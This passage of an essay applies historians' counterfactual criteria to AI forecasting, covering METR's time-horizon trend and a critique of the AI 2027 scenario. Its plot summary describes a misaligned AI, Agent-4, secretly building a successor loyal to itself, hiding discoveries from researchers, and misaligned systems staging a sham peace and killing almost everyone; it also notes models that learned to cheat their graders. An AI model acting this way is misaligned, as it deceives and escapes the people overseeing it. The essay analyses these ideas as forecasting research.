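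The four therefore recommended writing several scenarios side by side. Analysts first name the drivers, the forces most likely to shape the outcome, and separate those whose course seems settled from those whose course is uncertain. They then write a story for each important combination of the uncertain drivers and list early signs that events are following it. For AI, one driver might be electricity supply. In a scenario where power shortages slow progress, an early sign would be companies postponing data centres they had announced.

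Scenario planners usually let their stories diverge where confident forecasting becomes difficult, which gives them something like a historian's point of divergence. Some of their exercises need no baseline. Lebow describes how New York City tested its agencies before 2000 in case computers failed when the date changed. Officials were confident there would be no widespread breakdown, but they used these "future counterfactuals" to learn how the agencies would cope with a complex emergency.

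Early signs are harder to interpret without a baseline. Suppose AI systems can handle tasks twice as long as they could a year ago. That could mean progress is speeding up or slowing down, depending on how fast task length was growing before then.

### METR's trend

The best-known measure of that rate comes from METR, a research non-profit. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software, and timed skilled professionals on the majority. They then gave AI models the same tasks and estimated each model's 50% time horizon, the length of task at which it would succeed half the time. Length here means how long the task takes a person, not how long the AI runs. OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of two seconds, and its o3, from 2025, had one of 110 minutes.

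AI agents' time horizons had doubled about every seven months. The March 2025 estimate of the doubling time was 212 days, according to *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), and a later revision of the METR paper gives 207 days, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 166 to 240. Growth then seems to have sped up. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) estimated a doubling time of about 185 days for 2024 and 135 for the first part of 2025. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) puts the doubling time at four months.

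Shortening the doubling time from seven months to four makes the horizon almost fifteen times as long after three years. Suppose the horizon today is one hour. At seven months per doubling, it doubles about five times in those three years and reaches 35 hours, roughly a working week. At four months per doubling, it doubles nine times and reaches 512 hours, or about three months of full-time work. Even the ends of the revised paper's confidence interval give quite different horizons after three years, about 24 and 97 hours.

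Errors in the horizon estimates matter less, as long as they affect all models alike. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation. The horizon estimates were much less certain, and one kind of systematic error could make them too high or too low by a factor of 2.3. That is only 1.2 doublings, so at four months per doubling it would shift a forecast date by about five months.

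The most recent part of the record is the hardest to measure. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, from early 2026, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May 2026 METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable because the task set contained too few long tasks. A historian generally knows the weeks before a point of divergence as well as the years before them, but anyone extending METR's trend is least sure of its most recent part, which matters most for the projection.

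In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published new measurements for METR in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Their tests included much longer tasks and some that call for judgment. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America, but models did worse where a computer could not check the answer. For example, when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the designs useful.

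### Three meanings of "no change"

A scenario writer who wants a baseline in which nothing unusual happens still has to decide what stays the same. The horizon could stay at its current length. Its growth rate could stay the same, so that each doubling takes as long as the last. Or its growth could keep accelerating, so that each doubling takes, say, 10 per cent less time than the one before. The table starts from a horizon of one hour and a first doubling time of six months.

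| Time from now | Constant level | Constant growth rate | Constant acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1 hour | 4 hours | 4.3 hours |
| 2 years | 1 hour | 16 hours | 29 hours |
| 3 years | 1 hour | 64 hours | 415 hours |
| 4 years | 1 hour | 256 hours | about 40,000 hours |
| 5 years | 1 hour | 1,024 hours | no limit |

After one year, the second and third baselines are too close to distinguish using METR's measurements. After four years, one gives about a month and a half of full-time work and the other gives twenty years.

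Tetlock's finding that experts overestimate change does not necessarily favour the first column. A horizon that stayed at one hour would mean that companies had stopped improving their systems, a dramatic event that would need its own explanation. In a growing field, the status quo is a rate of improvement, so predicting that scores will stay the same means predicting a break with the past.

Progress that is steady in one unit may also be unsteady in another. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, estimated how hard METR's tasks are for AI and found that difficulty barely rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. They don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, but their result means that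 equal steps on METR's chart need not be equal gains in ability.

Growth could also level off. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted METR's data with a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises steeply and then flattens. Its inflection point, where growth begins to slow, fell on 6 June 2025. A sigmoid is at half its final height at that point, and the best models then had horizons of one and a half to two hours, so the fit implies a ceiling of three to four hours. Opus 4.6 passed that ceiling within months, even at the bottom of its confidence interval. METR had warned that small differences in early data can produce wildly different ceilings, and that seems to have happened here.

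Ge and colleagues, though, wanted to show that the same points could support very different curves, not to make a firm forecast. The failure of that fit also does not refute their explanation of the trend. They suggest that steady exponential growth may come from a series of technologies that each grow fast and then level off. Larger models drove the first stage, and training models to reason step by step drove the next. If so, someone who extends the trend is assuming that another technology will arrive in time.

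### The curve behind AI 2027

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others published in April 2025, describes AI systems taking over AI research during 2027. The forecasting model behind it estimated when a company would have a "superhuman coder". One version extended METR's time-horizon trend until the horizon was long enough for such a coder, and gave considerable weight to a curve on which each doubling takes about 10 per cent less time than the last.

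In June 2025 the blogger titotal objected that the authors had given little reason to expect this curve, and that it shoots up to infinity within a few years almost wherever it starts. The arithmetic behind the second complaint is simple. In the last column of the table, the doublings take 6 months, then 5.4, then 4.86, and so on. All of them together, however many there are, take

6 / (1 − 0.9) = 60 months.

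This sum does not include the starting horizon, so the curve would pass every limit in five years even if today's AI could manage only one-second tasks. Someone who uses the curve has therefore largely settled the date by choosing its shape, before looking at what AI can do now.

Kwa and colleagues point out that an AI able to do whatever people can do, however long it takes them, would have an infinite horizon, so the idea is coherent. Doubling times might well get shorter if AI systems were speeding up AI research. But that causal claim needs its own evidence, and a few years of data cannot show that each doubling will take 10% less time than the last.

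At first, AI progress was slower than the accelerating curve predicted. A commenter on the LessWrong thread *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) pointed out that the curve had AI completing four-hour tasks 80 per cent of the time by the end of 2025. OpenAI's GPT-5 had just scored 25 minutes on that measure.

The authors have since revised their forecasts several times. Their first milestone is now an automated coder, which they say exists once an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A later milestone is a superhuman AI researcher, which exists roughly when a company would rather rely on AI alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI.

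| Forecast made | Milestone | Expected date |
|---|---|---|
| Around the end of 2025 | Automated coder | Late 2029 (Kokotajlo's median) |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid 2028 (Kokotajlo's median) |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 50 per cent chance before 2029 (Kokotajlo) |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably 2027 (all the authors) |

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) explains the April revision. Kokotajlo had cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and had lowered the horizon he thought an automated coder would need, at 80 per cent reliability, from three years of work to one. A rough calculation, assuming plain exponential growth from a one-hour horizon, suggests that the first change matters more. It shortens the time to reach three years of work from 69 months to 50, while lowering the target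 to one year removes only another 6 months.

By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had become less happy with the method. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, they say it is unclear which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does. They add that people disagree strongly about how far the trend should accelerate, which can lead to vastly different predictions. They thereby concede a good part of titotal's criticism. They also began to extrapolate other quantities, such as how much AI speeds up software engineers' work.

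The November revision followed METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took this to mean that AI itself was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of that happening by November below 4 per cent. They then extended the new evidence in several ways, and got dates for a superhuman researcher more than a year apart from largely the same evidence, because they held different things constant each time. An exponential fitted to companies' own reports of how much AI speeds up their staff gave mid-2028. A straight line fitted to AI's skill at choosing experiments gave the second half of 2027. Their full model, restricted to runs that matched METR's estimate, gave February 2027.

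### A baseline from older technologies

Nguyen and Fithian cite "AI as Normal Technology", an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, as the stark alternative to *AI 2027*, which was published in the same month. Narayanan and Kapoor count even electricity and the internet as normal technologies, and think AI will probably change society as those did, over decades. Factories took that long to benefit fully from electric motors, because owners had to redesign buildings and working methods around them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect similar delays with AI, especially where mistakes are dangerous and organisations have to test each new use.

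Narayanan and Kapoor's baseline is the speed at which people have adopted earlier inventions. METR measures what AI can do in a test, so its trend could continue for years even if hospitals and law firms change slowly. The two baselines conflict most directly over AI research. A company that builds AI needs nobody else's permission to use it, and if AI speeds up the research that improves AI, slow adoption elsewhere may not affect the outcome much. Narayanan and Kapoor would reply that research also involves slow experiments and judgments that tests don't measure.

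Some recent evidence supports that reply. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons extrapolated from METR's with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. At 80 per cent reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as those for real work at OpenAI and 41 times as long as those at Google. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 20 months at the faster rate. The exact ratios are uncertain because Naam reconstructed METR's figures from a different index, and the comparison leaves out Anthropic, which may be ahead. But *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) also found a gap. Hong gave six leading models tasks from the work of Epoch AI, a research group, and none met the group's standard for its employees.

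A 20-month lag would not by itself justify a forecast of decades. If real work follows the same trend with a delay, the scenario writer only has to move her dates. Naam's more serious claim is that the gap is growing, which would mean that real work follows a slower trend. The evidence for that claim is limited, because the OpenAI comparison behind it covers only one company from June to October 2026.

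### How have cautious forecasts fared?

Forecasters who expected slower progress have a poor record on AI tests. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which works with Tetlock, ran a tournament for 169 people. About half were specialists, and the rest were superforecasters, who had done exceptionally well in earlier tournaments. The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the specialists gave it 8.6 per cent. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. When the institute checked the forecasts for this and three other tests that year, it found that superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 per cent, and specialists 24.6 per cent.

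Someone who underestimated language models in general would have made all four mistakes, so they were not independent. Still, the superforecasters had succeeded elsewhere partly by expecting the world to change slowly, and that habit seems to have hurt them here.

Following the trend would have helped, but not always enough. In January 2026 the forecaster Ajeya Cotra predicted the longest time horizon METR would measure by the end of the year. The best model then had a horizon of about five hours, and the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 by year's end. She guessed 24 because growth might have sped up. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) explains why this already looked much too low in early March. Opus 4.6 had come out only two and a half months after the previous leader, and its 12-hour horizon already accounted for more than half the doublings she had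 expected that year. The size of the jump is uncertain because the confidence interval is wide, but Cotra, who by then worked at METR, did not think this was an excuse for her forecast.

Bold forecasts have missed too. Greenblatt had seen reasonable arguments that horizons might reach eight hours by August 2025, but GPT-5's horizon that month was a little over two. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, put progress on measurable quantities at about 65 per cent of their scenario's pace, and later raised this to about 75. Progress in 2025 therefore fell between the old trend and the accelerating curve. By late 2026, if METR is right about Anthropic, it had also outpaced the authors' own more cautious model.

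### When a scenario leaves the trend

A scenario writer can use a trend to work out what she has to explain, even though the trend may not continue. Suppose that in her scenario AI can complete software tasks that take a person a year. Starting from Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February 2026, that requires about 7.4 doublings. At four months per doubling, AI would get there around the middle of 2028, and at seven months, around the middle of 2030. If she sets it in early 2027, each doubling has to take less than two months, and she should say what makes progress so fast. If she sets it in 2040, she should say what slows progress down. Without a baseline, writers tend to give reasons only for the futures they find surprising.

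Her baseline still depends on the causes that produced the trend. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, warns that extrapolation cannot predict breakthroughs or plateaus. It recommends comparing several trends, such as computing power and test scores, and becoming less confident when they diverge. Kwa and colleagues note that their own trend could slow if computing power grows more slowly, or speed up if AI helps with AI research.

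The writer therefore faces Goodman's problem of what to keep again. In the scenario where governments stop companies from training more powerful systems, she can't assume that horizons will keep doubling, because that training caused much of the doubling. She can use the trend in a scenario without the agreement, but with it she needs a theory of how much progress comes from larger training runs and how much from better use of existing models.

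The baseline can also change while a scenario's writer is working. The route the archduke's driver took in 1914 stays the same however historians revise their theories, so a small change to it remains small. But a scenario in which a superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027 was earlier than Kokotajlo's median forecast in August 2026 and matched it by November.

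## How well does an AI scenario meet the historians' criteria?

Most of the historians' criteria concern whether a scenario is right about what would lead to what, and it can be right about that even if its dates are wrong. Kokotajlo and Lifland wrote *AI 2027* with Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and the blogger Scott Alexander. It is a good test case because they worked out each step in unusual detail and invited others to check the results.

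The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that leads the field. During 2025 and 2026 it builds AI systems that speed up its own research. In February 2027 Chinese spies steal its best model, Agent-2, and China's leading company, DeepCent, gets much closer to OpenBrain. Agent-3 automates coding in March. By September Agent-4 is better at AI research than any person, but it is misaligned, meaning training has given it goals its makers did not intend. It secretly plans to build a successor that will serve Agent-4's goals. OpenBrain's safety team finds warning signs, someone leaks their memo, and in October a committee of executives and officials votes on whether to keep using Agent-4.

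In the "race" ending, the committee votes six to four to continue. Superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at every cognitive task, arrives in December. The American and Chinese systems, both misaligned, arrange a sham peace between their countries, build a robot economy and kill almost everyone in 2030. In the "slowdown" ending, the committee votes six to four to slow down. OpenBrain investigates Agent-4, shuts it down, absorbs its American rivals and trains more transparent systems, which turn out to be safe.

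### Which claims could turn out wrong?

Many of the claims are precise. In the scenario, by the end of 2026, AI uses 38 gigawatts of power worldwide, OpenBrain earns $35 billion a year, and 10,000 people protest against AI in Washington. Other claims would be hard to refute, such as the claim that the job market for junior software engineers is "in turmoil".

The scenario's dates are less exact than they appear. During 2027, its AI goes from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing all humans at everything. Kokotajlo and his co-authors say this could plausibly happen up to five times faster or slower, which means anywhere from ten weeks to five years. In November 2025 they clarified that 2027 had been their single most likely year when they published, and that their medians, the dates by which they gave even odds, were somewhat later.

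The story as a whole is harder to classify. In the podcast interview AXRP *50* (2026), Lifland says the team wanted it to be as plausible as possible for its level of detail. On the main points they chose what they thought most likely, but they gave Agent-4's particular goals a probability of perhaps 10 or 20 per cent.

Lifland also points out that choosing the most likely event at every step would make a story too uneventful. If something extraordinary has a 3 per cent chance of happening each month, the most likely outcome in any given month is that nothing extraordinary happens, but the chance of at least one such event over two years is about 52 per cent. A writer who wants a typical future therefore has to include some events she thinks are unlikely. This is reasonable, but readers need to know which events those are.

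### Three connecting principles

Most of the plot depends on three connecting principles:

- The research principle: AI that automates AI research will speed up its own improvement.
- The rivalry principle: companies and governments that fear losing a race will not accept delay.
- The training principle: training AI to succeed at difficult tasks will give it goals that nobody intended.

Lifland and his colleagues later gave the research principle an exact form. Suppose making AI software ten times as efficient requires multiplying all the research done so far by 10ᵝ, and the better AI can then do research 10ᴹ times as fast. With a fixed number of chips, progress keeps accelerating if M is greater than β.

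If β is 2, for example, each tenfold gain in efficiency requires 100 times as much accumulated research. If M is 2.3, research becomes about 200 times as fast, so each tenfold gain takes half as long as the one before. If M is 1.7, research becomes only 50 times as fast and each gain takes twice as long, so a modest error in M can change the predicted outcome from a slowdown to an explosion.

The team estimates β from the history of AI progress. M is harder to estimate because it depends on how fast AI improves at "research taste", the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments. Lifland told AXRP that almost nobody had studied this publicly. By November 2026 his group had some measurements to extrapolate, but experts still disagreed. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo put the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 above 50 per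 cent, while the researcher Ege Erdil put it at around 20 per cent.

Some evidence supports the training principle. Kokotajlo and his co-authors cite a case where OpenAI's models learned to cheat the system that graded them during training. This shows that training can produce behaviour nobody wanted, but Agent-4 goes much further by pursuing hidden goals across many tasks. Patel reports that Kokotajlo and Erdil also disagreed about how reassuring it is that current AIs mostly seem nice.

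### Do the principles undercut one another?

The research and rivalry principles support each other. When AI makes algorithmic progress 50 times as fast, a two-month lead equals about eight years of ordinary progress, so even a short delay gives up a large advantage. The slowdown ending is consistent with this. DeepCent works at about half OpenBrain's pace, so it would need roughly four months to make up a two-month gap. It catches up sooner because OpenBrain replaces a model that speeds up research 70-fold with a safer one that speeds it up 20-fold.

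The training principle causes more trouble. If training produces unintended goals, Agent-4 should have the same problem when it builds Agent-5, yet Agent-5 serves it faithfully. When Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, asked about this, Lifland replied that Agent-4 could put perhaps a thousand times as much research effort into the problem as OpenBrain's staff could, and that it holds back other work to gain time.

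This answer removes the contradiction but changes the principle to say that training produces unintended goals unless someone does enough good research to prevent them. People could then solve the problem too, if they had AI researchers they could trust or at least monitor. This happens in the *AI 2027* slowdown ending, where OpenBrain makes its models reason in readable English and uses them to develop better training methods. Both endings therefore assume that a large amount of AI research can solve the problem within months, and they differ in whether humans or Agent-4 benefit.

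Another difficulty is the secrecy in the scenario, where Congress and the public learn about Agent-4 only through a leak. OpenBrain's competitors are three to nine months behind in the story, but Lifland and Kokotajlo judged in February 2026 that the real gap between the top American companies was no more than two months. A closer race strengthens the rivalry principle, but Lifland accepts that it would also narrow the gap between a company's private systems and what the public can see.

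The follow-up scenario *What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control* (2026) explores this weakness. It gives OpenBrain two strong American competitors, each only a month behind, and questions whether OpenBrain could shut down Agent-4 so easily.

### Chips, electricity and experiments

In a scenario about the future, physical limits take the place of the known facts in Levy's rule of historical accuracy. In *AI 2027*, American AI uses 33 gigawatts by the end of 2026, or 2.5 per cent of the country's generating capacity. That share is small, but a company also needs the power where its data centres are, and OpenBrain alone needs 6 gigawatts.

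Lifland and Kokotajlo found that computing power had grown roughly as fast as predicted in 2025, with the possible exception of the largest training runs. They thought no leading company had trained a model with substantially more computing power than OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released that February. In the scenario, OpenBrain's model of late 2025 uses 50 times as much as GPT-4, and the company is building data centres for a run ten times that size. They were very unsure about the real figures, because companies publish little about their training runs.

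The events of 2027 depend much less on new hardware. The forecast behind them assumes that after OpenBrain automates coding, it gets no more chips and only learns to use its existing ones better. Computing time for experiments is then the scarce resource.

"AI 2027" allows for this bottleneck. In March 2027, Agent-3 gives OpenBrain the equivalent of 50,000 copies of its best coder, each working at 30 times human speed, but algorithmic progress becomes only four times as fast. By September, there are 300,000 copies of Agent-4 thinking at 50 times human speed, and progress is 50 times as fast. If the computing power for experiments stays about the same, OpenBrain has to learn roughly 50 times as much from each unit of it as before.

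Better coding alone could not achieve this. Lifland says that in the team's newer model, even unlimited coding labour would speed up research only about 15-fold. The rest of the speedup has to come from choosing better experiments. According to a note to the slowdown ending in *AI 2027*, anything above about 25-fold requires judgment substantially better than that of the best human researchers. So the scenario is plausible despite a shortage of chips only if AI's research taste improves very quickly. The value of M depends on the same improvement.

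Lifland has admitted that the original timeline model mishandled diminishing returns. It assumed that progress would be twice as fast if AI made researchers twice as productive, but discoveries get harder as researchers use up the easy ones. As a result, the model predicted full coding automation too early. He defends the separate calculation for progress after that point, because it starts with how long humans would need to make the remaining discoveries. For example, if humans would need three years and AI makes the work five times as fast, it takes about seven months.

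### Would Ferguson admit these decisions?

There are no records of a meeting set in October 2027, but we can apply Ferguson's rule by asking whether people are already discussing the options that the committee and the two governments face in the scenario.

AI workers and campaigners are discussing a slowdown. Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) reports that these employees asked Washington to help build a plan for one. The same month, the AI Futures Project, the non-profit that published *AI 2027*, called for a "verified slowdown" agreed between the United States and China, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Campaigners have also drafted a treaty to halt AI development, If Anyone Builds It's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which cites nuclear arms agreements as precedents. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, diplomats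 consider a joint research project and an international regulator, both of which had appeared in published proposals.

These options pass Ferguson's test as easily as Ludendorff's larger army did, but they have the same weakness, because a proposal by employees or campaigners does not show that a government could carry it out. Axios describes a gridlocked Congress, tensions with China and an administration that had only just accepted the idea of AI safety. Kokotajlo said it was worth recommending a good plan even to an audience that was "probably not going to listen". Capoccia and Kelemen's stricter rule would probably exclude such an option.

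The team drew on about 25 tabletop exercises for the decisions in the scenario, with players taking the roles of companies and governments. These exercises are a reasonable substitute for documents, since they can reveal options a writer would have missed. But players don't risk losing an election or a war, so their choices are weaker evidence than those of real officials.

An AI scenario can also influence the people it describes, which a counterfactual about the past cannot do. Vice-President JD Vance has read *AI 2027*, according to Axios. If American officials now discuss stopping a misaligned model, they may be doing so partly because of the scenario. Ferguson's rule, which admits only alternatives that people at the time are known to have considered, therefore works best with records from before the scenario was published.

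### What could interrupt the sequence?

The scenario includes plenty of public opposition. In October 2027 a fifth of Americans name AI as the country's most important problem, Congress issues subpoenas, and foreign leaders demand a pause. This pressure leads to the committee's vote but does not decide its outcome. Outside the scenario, the State of AI Report notes that resistance to data centres became an American campaign issue in 2026.

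Whether such resistance could stop the sequence depends on its timing. Blocking data centres before AI automates coding would slow the growth of computing power and delay everything that follows. Blocking them afterwards would matter much less, if the research principle is right, because OpenBrain would by then be making progress mainly by using its existing chips better. The same applies to a Chinese blockade of Taiwan, which produces most American AI chips. Restrictions that OpenBrain itself placed on a dangerous model would take effect much sooner. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain first locks the shared memory that lets copies of Agent-4 coordinate, and shuts Agent-4 down only after researchers catch it hiding discoveries.

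Accidents play a surprisingly small part in the scenario. Lifland thinks the team probably should have included more extraordinary events, though he knew that critics would then attack each one as improbable. Historians of 1914 would recognise the problem, since a story in which a driver's wrong turn in Sarajevo helped lead to a world war would have seemed contrived in 1913.

A delay could also change the outcome without preventing superintelligence. *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) recommends, but does not predict, a future in which the American and Chinese governments postpone superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. If the consequent is "superintelligence arrives", the postponement only delays it, but if the consequent is "humans lose control of AI", the postponement might prevent it, because researchers could use the ten years to make AI safe.

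### How have the predictions fared?

Lifland and Kokotajlo compared their predictions for 2025 with what happened. Some of the results are below.

| Prediction | In the scenario | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, a software test, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| A valuation of $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
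| Lead over American competitors | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

The software score had started at 72 per cent, so it made only about a fifth of the expected gain. Their overall estimate of 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, later raised to 75, depends on how they averaged the predictions. With the original data, averaging by category gave 58 to 66 per cent, while counting each prediction separately gave a mean of 75 and a median of 84. They preferred the categories because seven of the fifteen predictions were about computing power.

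Other forecasters made mistakes similar to the scenario's. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey designed partly to track an "AI 2027 worldview". Respondents expected a score of 88 per cent on the same software test by the end of 2025, but the actual score was 81. They also underestimated the combined revenue of the leading AI companies by a factor of about two.

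Measuring pace can show that a prediction is late, but never that it is wrong. The State of AI Report grades its annual forecasts more harshly, marking 33 of 69 as hits, 13 as partly right and 23 as misses. It makes sense to call a forecast of a company's valuation late. But the predicted size of OpenBrain's lead was a claim about how the industry would look, and by early 2026 it was wrong.

In the scenario, AI makes software research 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026. Lifland's group inferred a similar factor, 1.7, in November, though the two figures may not measure exactly the same thing. By the end of 2026, the scenario's leading company also reaches $55 billion in annualised revenue and a valuation of $2.5 trillion. In a typical run of the original model at the scenario's speed, AI completes coding tasks of about three working weeks with 80 per cent reliability, but Lifland and Kokotajlo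 warned that such long tasks would be hard to measure.

These results mostly test trends. Kokotajlo and his co-authors say that their forecasts up to 2026 rely heavily on extending straight lines, and that their uncertainty grows sharply after that. The 1.7 figure supports the claim that AI can speed up research, but it is little evidence of whether the effect will be self-reinforcing. None of the graded predictions shows how a real committee would vote on Agent-4.

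Kokotajlo's record is another reason to take him seriously. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* presents the scenario as the sequel to one he wrote in 2021. In that earlier scenario, more than a year before ChatGPT, he correctly predicted American controls on chip exports and training runs costing $100 million. He also got many things wrong, and a good record on technology and policy does not show how a superhuman AI would behave.

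When events fall behind schedule, Lifland and Kokotajlo lengthen the timetable. At 65 per cent of the original pace, the period from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, or from mid-2028 to mid-2030 after allowing for slower growth in chips and staff. The events stay in the same order, but a slower sequence would give governments longer to respond and competitors longer to catch up, so it could end differently.

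### Which criteria carry over?

The minimal-rewrite rule fails for the scenario as a whole, because there is no actual 2027 to alter. It does work for the committee vote, where having two members change sides turns the race ending into the slowdown ending and leaves everything before October the same. Comparing the two endings is a good way to examine how much depends on one decision. But the slowdown ending also requires good luck later on, as Lifland agrees, so the vote doesn't fully explain the better result.

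The theoretical and statistical criteria are hard to meet for a different reason. Economists can study how earlier inventions spread, and researchers can measure how existing AI helps programmers, but nobody has observed an AI more capable than every human expert. Kokotajlo and his co-authors compare guessing such an AI's strategy to predicting the moves of a much stronger chess player.

| Criterion | Does it carry over? | What it requires of an AI scenario |
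|---|---|---|
| Clarity | Intact | Dates and thresholds, with a note on which events are likely and which are illustrations |
| Cotenability | Intact | Applying each principle to every actor, including AI that trains other AI |
| Projectability | Intact | Predictions that test the principles as well as the trends |
| Comparison with rivals | Intact | Competing scenarios with different principles |
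| Historical accuracy | With changes | Respect for limits on chips, power and experiments |
| Ferguson's rule | With changes | Evidence that people with power are considering the option |
| Redirecting counterfactuals | With changes | A statement of whether a delay would count as a different outcome |
| Theory and statistics | Only for the early steps | An admission of where tested knowledge runs out |
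| Minimal rewrite | Only between branches | A small change at a stated point in the story |

Projectability may even work better for AI scenarios than for history. Readers will be able to check much of *AI 2027* against what happens in 2027, but they can never check a claim about President Gore against a real Gore presidency. They also can't check claims about a branch of an AI scenario that the world does not take. If governments stop a model like Agent-4, nobody will see what would have happened if they had let it run.

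### A missing step or a persuasive story?

The best argument for applying these standards to scenarios is that they can reveal a gap in a plan even when the exact story is very unlikely. Lifland says the team spent some time trying to write a better slowdown ending that would still work if two or three months were not enough to make AI safe, but they could not find a version that seemed realistic because it required too much cooperation between governments. A general recommendation to "slow down if necessary" would have hidden this problem.

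But a detailed story can also persuade people of more than the evidence supports. Lifland told AXRP that a scenario feels "more pressing or real" than an abstract argument, and that Alexander's lively rewriting probably contributed a lot to the success of *AI 2027*. The technical detail about how spies could copy Agent-2 may make its theft convincing to a reader. That detail is some evidence that the theft is feasible, but it is not evidence that Agent-4 would be misaligned.

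Lifland replies that every real future will contain many unlikely details, so the improbability of each one is no objection to the scenario as a whole. This is right, and a critic therefore should not reject the scenario just by multiplying the probabilities of its steps. It also means that the details cannot make the broader claims more credible unless they supply evidence for those claims.

AI 2027 includes a second ending partly so that readers would not think the team too confident. Both endings share the same events up to October 2027, including the automation of research and the misalignment of Agent-4, so someone who reads only these two may conclude that the future depends on one vote. To test the research principle, a reader needs a rival scenario in which AI automates coding but progress then slows because experiments take too long. To test the training principle, she needs one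 in which Agent-4 turns out to be trustworthy.
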